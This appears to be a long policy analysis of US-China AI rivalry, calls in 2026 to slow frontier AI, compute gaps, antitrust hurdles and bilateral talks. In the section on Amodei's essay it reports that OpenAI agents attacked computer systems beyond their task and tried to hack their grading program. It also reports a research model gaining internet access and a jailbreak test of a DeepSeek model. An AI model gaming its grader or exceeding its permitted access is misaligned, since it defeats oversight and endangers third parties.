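Tucker reported that the White House was working on safety measures with the companies, but the terms remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the measures would delay a dangerous model. The August reviews also leave a large gap by exempting open models, whose code users can adapt. Many of these models come from Chinese companies. The exemption covers new models as well as those people have already downloaded, which the government could do little to recall. A senior executive at one company briefed on the policy said it made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous.

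## The claim that slowing AI would hand the lead to China

The US government's August reviews exempted open models, many of them Chinese, and a slowdown by American companies alone would leave out every developer in China. Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would therefore hand China the lead. They rely on contest framing, which presents AI development mainly as a security competition between the United States and China. The argument runs as follows:

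1. A lead in frontier AI gives a country decisive military or political power.
2. China is close enough to the United States to take the lead.
3. China would keep going if the United States slowed down.
4. American restraint is therefore dangerous.

In the earlier game between two states, if the United States is certain that China will race, it does better to race too, unless a race is likely to end in a disaster worse than falling behind.

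### Who makes the argument

During the Cold War, the United States could catch up in missiles by building more. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, as saying that AI may be different because better AI helps build the next generation of AI, so a country that fell behind might never catch up. Anduril sells AI-driven weapons, so Brose has an interest in the matter.

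Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives a more detailed version. It describes two possible futures, one with American models 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and one with them only a few months ahead. Anthropic warns that powerful AI could let the Chinese Communist Party carry out surveillance and repression without the large numbers of people they have always required. It also expects armed forces to field some new AI capabilities within weeks. If a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos first, Beijing would have had first use of a model that finds and combines software flaws by itself.

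Anthropic adds that a close race would be bad for safety, because companies on both sides would test their models less before release and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a close rival makes the leader reckless, supports this. Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

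Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, had made a similar case to a Senate subcommittee. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) said that China wanted dominance rather than coexistence, and that access to advanced chips was the most important factor the United States could control in China's progress.

Neither document argues against slowing down. Both mainly recommend tighter export controls, and Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. Tighter controls and pacing are compatible if the American lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety.

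### Would a lead be decisive?

Cybersecurity provides the best evidence that a small lead can matter. Anthropic reports that the makers of Firefox, with access to the Mythos model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model and a few months' head start could have exploited such bugs before anyone fixed them.

Other military uses take longer. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, calls the present American lead "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. The Pentagon's experience supports both views. It put new models into use within months, but its Maven targeting system grew out of a project already under way in 2018.

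In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would outweigh factories, energy, alliances and logistics. If AI did become that powerful, it is not obvious that the country that built it would still control it. But Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

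Brose's claim that a lead could become permanent depends on AI speeding up AI research more for the leader than for the follower. That has not clearly happened so far. American companies have led since 2023 on a capabilities index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A compounding lead should have grown steadily, but this one has gone up and down. The past three years are weaker evidence about a period when AI does most of the research.

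### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most recent estimates put the American lead at between four and nine months. Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months as the United States tightened its restrictions. In April, however, Caixin Global (2026) reported a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7 percent apart in performance. These figures can be consistent, since a few percentage points on a test may take months to gain.

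Estimates of the lag can differ even when they use the same data. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points and four months since January 2026. But Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier rises 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that new models arrive in jumps, so an analyst must either match a Chinese model with the nearest American one above or below it, or compare smoothed trends.

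The gap also varies by skill. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was close to the American leaders on some general measures when it came out in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents tests by British and American government institutes, including a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

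Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, soon did better. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on simulated computer networks. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released in October, roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, though neither finished the hardest network. In July, the institute had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyberattack tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On a broader index, K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

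Chinese models are close enough that they could catch up if American developers stopped for a year. Moving ahead would depend more on computing capacity, where the American advantage is much larger.

### Chips, data centers and electricity

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They measured the buildings' cooling equipment in satellite photographs, worked out how much power it could support, and used Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were inside. They put the site at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, or 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their range is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of it is about an eighth of Colossus 2. They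 expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Chip production explains much of the difference. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output of computing power at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Chhabra's testimony implied a larger gap of perhaps 400 to one, with American-designed chips about four times as capable and perhaps 100 times as numerous.

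The gap in output between Nvidia and Huawei may widen, even though China is learning to make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink to 11-fold by 2028, but by then Nvidia should also get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei does. Together, these advantages would leave Huawei with about 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

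China has more computing capacity than its own chip production provides, because Chinese companies also use American chips that they buy, smuggle or rent abroad. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much total compute as China, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. American companies also plan to spend far more. Brookings, a Washington research institute, reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

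China has an advantage in electricity supply. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and Chhabra reported that it keeps far more in reserve. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one* (Tian and Wen, 2026) argues that this advantage could help China narrow the gap. Horinger suggests that power is of limited use without enough good chips.

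American policy could change these figures quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a middle path between trading away export controls and enforcing them strictly as the most likely outcome. Selling chips to China could shrink the US lead as much as a modest slowdown would.

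### How long could a US slowdown last?

If the United States leads China by G months and slows to a pace of u while China progresses at a pace of c, where 1 is the normal pace of the frontier, China catches up after G/(c − u) months. For example, if the United States halves its pace and China progresses at the normal pace, a seven-month lead lasts 7/(1 − 0.5) = 14 months.

| Assumption | u | c | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 9-month lead |
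|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stops, China keeps its pace | 0 | 1 | 4 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| US goes at half pace, China keeps its pace | 0.5 | 1 | 8 months | 14 months | 18 months |
| US goes at half pace, China slows by a quarter | 0.5 | 0.75 | 16 months | 28 months | 36 months |

The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would allow a complete stop for one to two years, or development at half pace for two to four, even if China did not slow down. Gaining that lead would therefore make restraint easier. These estimates would be too long if China bought many more chips or if AI began to speed up Chinese research.

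If the United States slowed AI development, China might slow down too, because its developers learn from American models. One method is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such outputs. *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that US officials have warned that some distillation may infringe intellectual property. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) writes that Washington and the American laboratories moved against distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips at the same time in November.

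Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models. Yet Chinese developers have broadly kept up since 2023. If Parrack is right, their own research accounts for only about 53 percent (1/1.9) of the frontier's pace, and the rest probably comes from learning from American models and methods.

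During a slowdown, Chinese developers could catch up by imitating existing American models, but to move ahead they would have to rely on their own research. On these figures, they would then advance at 0.53 of the normal pace while American developers advanced at 0.5, so the Chinese would gain about ten days of progress a year. If American developers stopped completely, the Chinese would gain more than six months a year. The claim that slowing down would hand China the lead is therefore a much stronger objection to a long American halt than to a partial slowdown.

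Parrack argues that an American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 1/3.5, or 29 percent, of its own computing capacity and use the rest for safety work and customers. But China might pool its computing capacity while American companies kept theirs separate. If the American total were nine times the Chinese total and nine companies shared it equally, each would have no more than a single Chinese project. Parrack also argues that a lead is worth little if spies can steal the models, and that a slowdown would give companies time to improve their security.

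Most safety rules would slow development far less than any case in the table. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would use up perhaps 1 or 2 percent of a tenfold compute advantage. It adds that most people who want a complete pause want China to pause too. The fear of losing the lead is a reason to oppose a joint pause only if China would refuse to join or would cheat.

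### What China is trying to do

Chinese policy emphasizes putting AI to use. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. In *China’s Campaign to Steal America’s AI Edge*, Chan (2026) said they wanted to use AI as a tool for other goals. Brookings describes Chinese races for efficient models, wide adoption and integration into the rest of the economy, but notes that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI.

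This evidence weakens the claim that Beijing is racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It does not show that China would slow down, since a government can want useful AI and still welcome a chance to overtake the United States. Anthropic also treats adoption as part of the contest, because China might gain more from slightly weaker models if its factories and armed forces adopted them faster. But a slowdown in frontier research would not have to hold back American adoption, since Parrack's version lets companies keep deploying the models they have.

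Chinese leaders talk about both competition and risk. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, President Xi Jinping told officials to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and core technologies and to seize the initiative in AI. Chhabra read this as a plan to overtake the United States. Xi also said at the meeting that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems. Three months earlier, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had said at Davos that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence without working brakes. Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, has joined Western colleagues in warning that people could lose control of advanced AI.

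Such statements are easy to make, and the safety records Anthropic cites suggest that Chinese companies have done less on safety than their American rivals. But the statements make it harder to assume that Beijing would reject restraint whatever the terms. Beijing's response to the developers' call of September 2026 is more direct evidence.

The Chinese armed forces also fear falling behind. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports that The New York Times reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies and found military researchers worried that American AI could help locate and strike China's nuclear missiles. If that became possible, China might be unable to retaliate after a first strike. An American lead meant to deter China could therefore persuade Beijing that slowing down is too dangerous, which is the security dilemma Jervis described.

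### The critics and the replies

Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect slower AI development to let China win misjudge Beijing's capabilities. The comparison with the missile gap works best for computing capacity, because the United States is far ahead and companies and officials who want faster development benefit from alarm about China. It works less well for AI models, because the American lead of several months is much smaller than its lead in missiles turned out to be.

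Analysts also have better evidence now than in 1960, when American analysts had few photographs of Soviet missile bases. Anyone can download and test Kimi K3, and Cottier and Bye could count cooling units at Horinger. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec cautions in The Cipher Brief that China also has unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than it looks. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb years before most American officials expected, and people who rely on today's lead could likewise underestimate how soon China will catch up.

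Other critics object to the language of a race even if China is a serious competitor. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race can create fear and crowd out discussion of cooperation, even if nobody is racing. An actual race can lead developers to neglect safety and provoke conflict. If someone wins, power may become too concentrated. The first danger closely resembles securitization, in which a claim about survival pushes other concerns aside.

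ÓhÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which argues that Americans were claiming China was racing to superintelligence, though Chinese policy offered little evidence of this. If the United States acted on that belief, China might conclude that it had to race. Chan's testimony a year later supported this reading of Chinese policy.

Anthropic's paper addresses parts of this criticism. It describes the competition as a continuing contest over who sets the rules for AI, not a race with a finish line. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but expects them to go best if the United States has a large lead. The company also judges China largely by what the Chinese government already does with AI, including surveillance in Xinjiang and military work on drone swarms, so its argument does not depend on a Chinese plan to build superintelligence.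 Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's concern about safety also applies to the future Anthropic prefers, though a country with a two-year lead would have less reason to cut corners than one with a two-month lead.

Bauschard raises the harder question for Anthropic of how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A lead of 12 to 24 months would let the United States slow down alone for longer. But a Chinese government that feared for its nuclear missiles would have good reason to use that time to catch up, and to reject any agreement that kept it behind.

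## The 2026 call by AI developers to slow down, and the responses in Washington and Beijing

Anthropic has argued that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous, yet in September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American developers to slow down. Employees across the industry had made a more modest request in July. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that more than 1,100 people at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) by 28 July. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research.

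ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) treated the statement as a call to slow down, but the signatories asked only for the means to do so if it became necessary. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. By mid-September there were nearly 1,400 of them, according to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

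On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and published a post accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the post, which had 172 million views within about a week. Amodei published his essay four days after the resignation.

### What Amodei proposed

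In June, Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions moved too slowly for AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) added that developers were moving too fast, and gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. He wrote that it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

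The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He said less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

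Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models show such faults often enough to study. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take out of order:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
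2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The essay did not commit the company to any particular speed, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

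Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether an industry should police itself at all. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank. Anthropic's evaluators have no such penalties behind them. They could still expose a broken promise if the company lets them publish what they find.

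### The condition about China

Amodei wrote that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Otherwise, he argued, those projects would pull ahead and either lose control of their AI or use it to dominate democracies militarily. To protect the lead, he wanted to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stop unauthorized distillation, and strengthen security at AI companies.

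This condition limits how much time a slowdown can gain. If China keeps its pace, American developers can delay by no more than their lead, which is roughly four to nine months. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two", which his own rule allows only if China also slows down or the lead grows.

In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) supports outside evaluators but argues that the chip and distillation demands antagonize China, the country whose cooperation matters most. Shultz also disputes Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" a loss of control, and Amodei's own list of incidents supports this objection.

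### What other developers said and did

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, responded favorably, according to Karpf. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described a global call that was "gaining traction". A Google researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had already listed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a supporter of having the ability to slow down. But Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, saw little substantive engagement with the details. He and his colleague Scott Singer noted that the companies had not agreed whether pacing should limit a model's abilities, the compute used for research, or something else.

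| Company | Position on pacing | Conduct, August to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed it | Began work with embedded evaluators; released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November |
| OpenAI | Favorable; later proposed common limits | Paused some work twice; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November |
| Google | Supported having the option | Said in October that AI had not much sped up its own progress |
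| xAI (SpaceX) | Favorable | Musk predicted in November that Grok 5 would soon pass a leading Anthropic model |

OpenAI came closest to an actual slowdown. On 18 August, before Amodei's essay, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

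Both pauses were short, and the second was a response to a particular failure. Neither committed OpenAI to slower progress. OpenAI probably gave up more when it canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out about seven weeks after that report.

The available measurements show no general slowdown. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models and found fast progress in skills useful for AI research. Work on the models released in November began before Amodei's essay, so their scores cannot show what the companies decided afterward.

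Anthropic's unreleased models are more informative. 机器之心 reports that the company's charts include internal models from August, September and November, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2. Anthropic may have held that model back out of caution, or it may not have finished preparing it for release. Either way, the company kept building better models after its chief executive called for a slower pace.

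### The response in Washington

Trump initially denied the danger, calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press. His posts that week also stressed winning the competition, and *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) praised his instincts. Amodei could hardly dismiss the argument about competition, because in the essay he had agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

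On 29 September Trump hosted the companies' leaders at the White House and published an "Accord on Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. They do not address how quickly companies build their models.

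TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that the president also supported building more computing capacity, which would tend to speed up AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

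On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, the Washington Examiner reported. The appointment placed AI policy partly under a security official. An intelligence chief may see a threat in what AI systems do or in how fast China is catching up, so the appointment could help either side of the argument.

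Trump, who had earlier called the danger unreal, softened his language in November. He told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

### The response in Beijing

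China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". In *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed the Chinese newspaper Global Times' criticism of his proposed restrictions.

Singer attributes the ministry's reaction partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. He thinks it probably reflects current relations between the two countries rather than a permanent position, and could change if Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The terms Amodei proposed support this reading, since he asked China to accept both a slowdown and export controls meant to keep it behind. Beijing's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would answer a proposal for equal limits. Later that month, Washington took steps to set up a hotline with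 Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

Distrust of the American companies extends to Chinese engineers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code for AI chips at DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match his own work within six months or a year. He wrote that if he held back, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu is only one engineer, but the competition between companies that kept him working would exist even if the two governments were friendly.

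### The antitrust obstacle

American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, because these may leave customers with less choice or higher prices. A joint promise to delay better models could look like such an agreement, even if its purpose was safety. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

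Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman replied that safety work didn't have to wait for one. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Leicht adds that a president who disliked a slowdown might use antitrust law to stop it.

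Antitrust law does not prevent a company from slowing down on its own. OpenAI began its second pause two days after the subscribers sued. Antitrust risk can therefore help explain why the companies have no joint limit, but not why each of them kept up its own pace.

### A common measure of progress

To share a limit, companies would first need a way to measure how close each was to it. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain level, to be set by the industry, until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior.

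Such a process may have little time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss, stated as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expected new transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI would take about 11 months to cross that range at the earlier rate, but about seven weeks at the recent rate.

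The companies' loss figures are not yet comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces, which lowers the loss on each piece and makes the models look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character would correct for this. The companies would also need to test their models on the same text, whereas OpenAI tested on its own code.

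On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's loss curve. Kaplan considers loss a good research tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he warns that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks that a full pacing system would have to address, including that it doesn't account for later reinforcement learning. He describes companies adopting such limits individually, which may carry less legal risk than a joint agreement.

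The exchange did not slow either company, but each gave its main competitor information that developers usually keep secret. If they can do that voluntarily, commercial secrecy may be less of an obstacle to pacing than it appears.

### How far rivalry with China explains the result

Rivalry is a strong explanation for the government's refusal to require or organize a slowdown. Trump stressed staying ahead in September, and his later tolerance for guardrails depended on the gap with China. But he also called the danger a hoax, which would be a reason to reject a slowdown even without a rival, so it is hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

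The companies' conduct is harder to explain by competition with China. Under Amodei's rule, American developers could have given up several months of progress without letting China pass them, but there is little sign that they did. Competition among American companies is a better explanation. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October and released its strongest public model two weeks later. Karpf had observed in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model shows that commercial pressure has limits, at least when a model fails the company's own tests.

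Developers also disagreed about the danger. Google DeepMind said in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, which undercut Amodei's first reason for slowing down. By the end of November, however, its chief technologist, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic thought its models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. They were very uncertain about that figure.

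It is also too early to call the effort a failure. Amodei's essay was less than three months old when Kaplan published the loss curve. In 1958, the joint halt to nuclear testing began seven months after the Soviet Union announced that it would stop its own tests, even though three governments were already paying attention to the issue.

### What the November elections may change

In September, Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. Democrats won both houses by wide margins in November and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The news site Transformer found that AI decided few races, but campaign groups favoring safety rules did well and those backed by the AI industry did poorly.

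The same month, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislators require risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considered stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei wants US states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

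A federal limit on the pace of AI development would bind all American developers at once, so none would have to slow down alone, and following a law would carry less antitrust risk than a private agreement. But Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

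## US–China talks on AI and proposals for a mutual slowdown

A federal law could bind every American developer but no Chinese one. In 2026 the US and Chinese governments began to discuss AI directly. By December they had agreed to keep talking, to warn each other about incidents and, by one American account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI or how capable its models may become.

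### What the governments agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators from both countries took over most of the coordination, and the talks were likely to focus on export controls and rules for models.

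Trump played down the next summit, held in Washington in September. "I want to leave it exactly where it is," he said of AI on 24 September, adding that China agreed (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Two days later, the two governments issued separate statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. China's foreign ministry also announced a November dialogue and a channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The ministry added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

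The American statement did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In talks before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

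The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favored "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this agreement one of the trip's major achievements.

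The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither agreement. It reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It uses the term "artificial intelligence", although the White House had said in September that both leaders would call it "super intelligence".

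| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | White House statement | Foreign ministry statement | None |
| Incident channel | White House statement | Foreign ministry statement | None |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in an interview | Absent from Xinhua's account | Undefined |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | Only Xi's general call for human control | None; concerns use |

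The dialogue and the channel are the firmest results because both governments put them in writing. In their accounts of the Shenzhen meeting, neither Xinhua nor Bessent said whether the dialogue's November session took place.

Beijing may well accept the military principle too. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But in a single sentence, Bessent described the new agreement first as covering "any" military decisions and then only "major" actions. Without a shared text, neither government can hold the other to the stricter version. The looser version would permit a weapon to choose its own targets within an operation that a human has approved, which is close to the use Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon.

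The incident channel could stop a government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack. It might also make restraint more attractive if it carried convincing evidence of danger. But reporting a failure reveals something about what a government's models can do, so both governments have reason to report little. The channel would not itself limit AI development, just as the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 did not limit any weapons. The superpowers did, however, sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than two months after agreeing to set up the hotline.

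### Chip controls and the rejection of global governance

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. This partly reversed an earlier loosening. In January, according to The Washington Times, the administration had lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, subject to a 25 percent tax. By May no sale had gone through, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that Chinese policy was one obstacle.

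Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build up domestic suppliers. He also argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between competing for that lead and the military principle, which is reasonable because neither side would have to slow its research to honor the principle.

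The administration's objections to international rules go beyond China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xi had called in July for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kratsios's objection would not rule out a cap between two countries, but he might see a cap with a permanent inspectorate as the "globalist scheme of control" he rejects.

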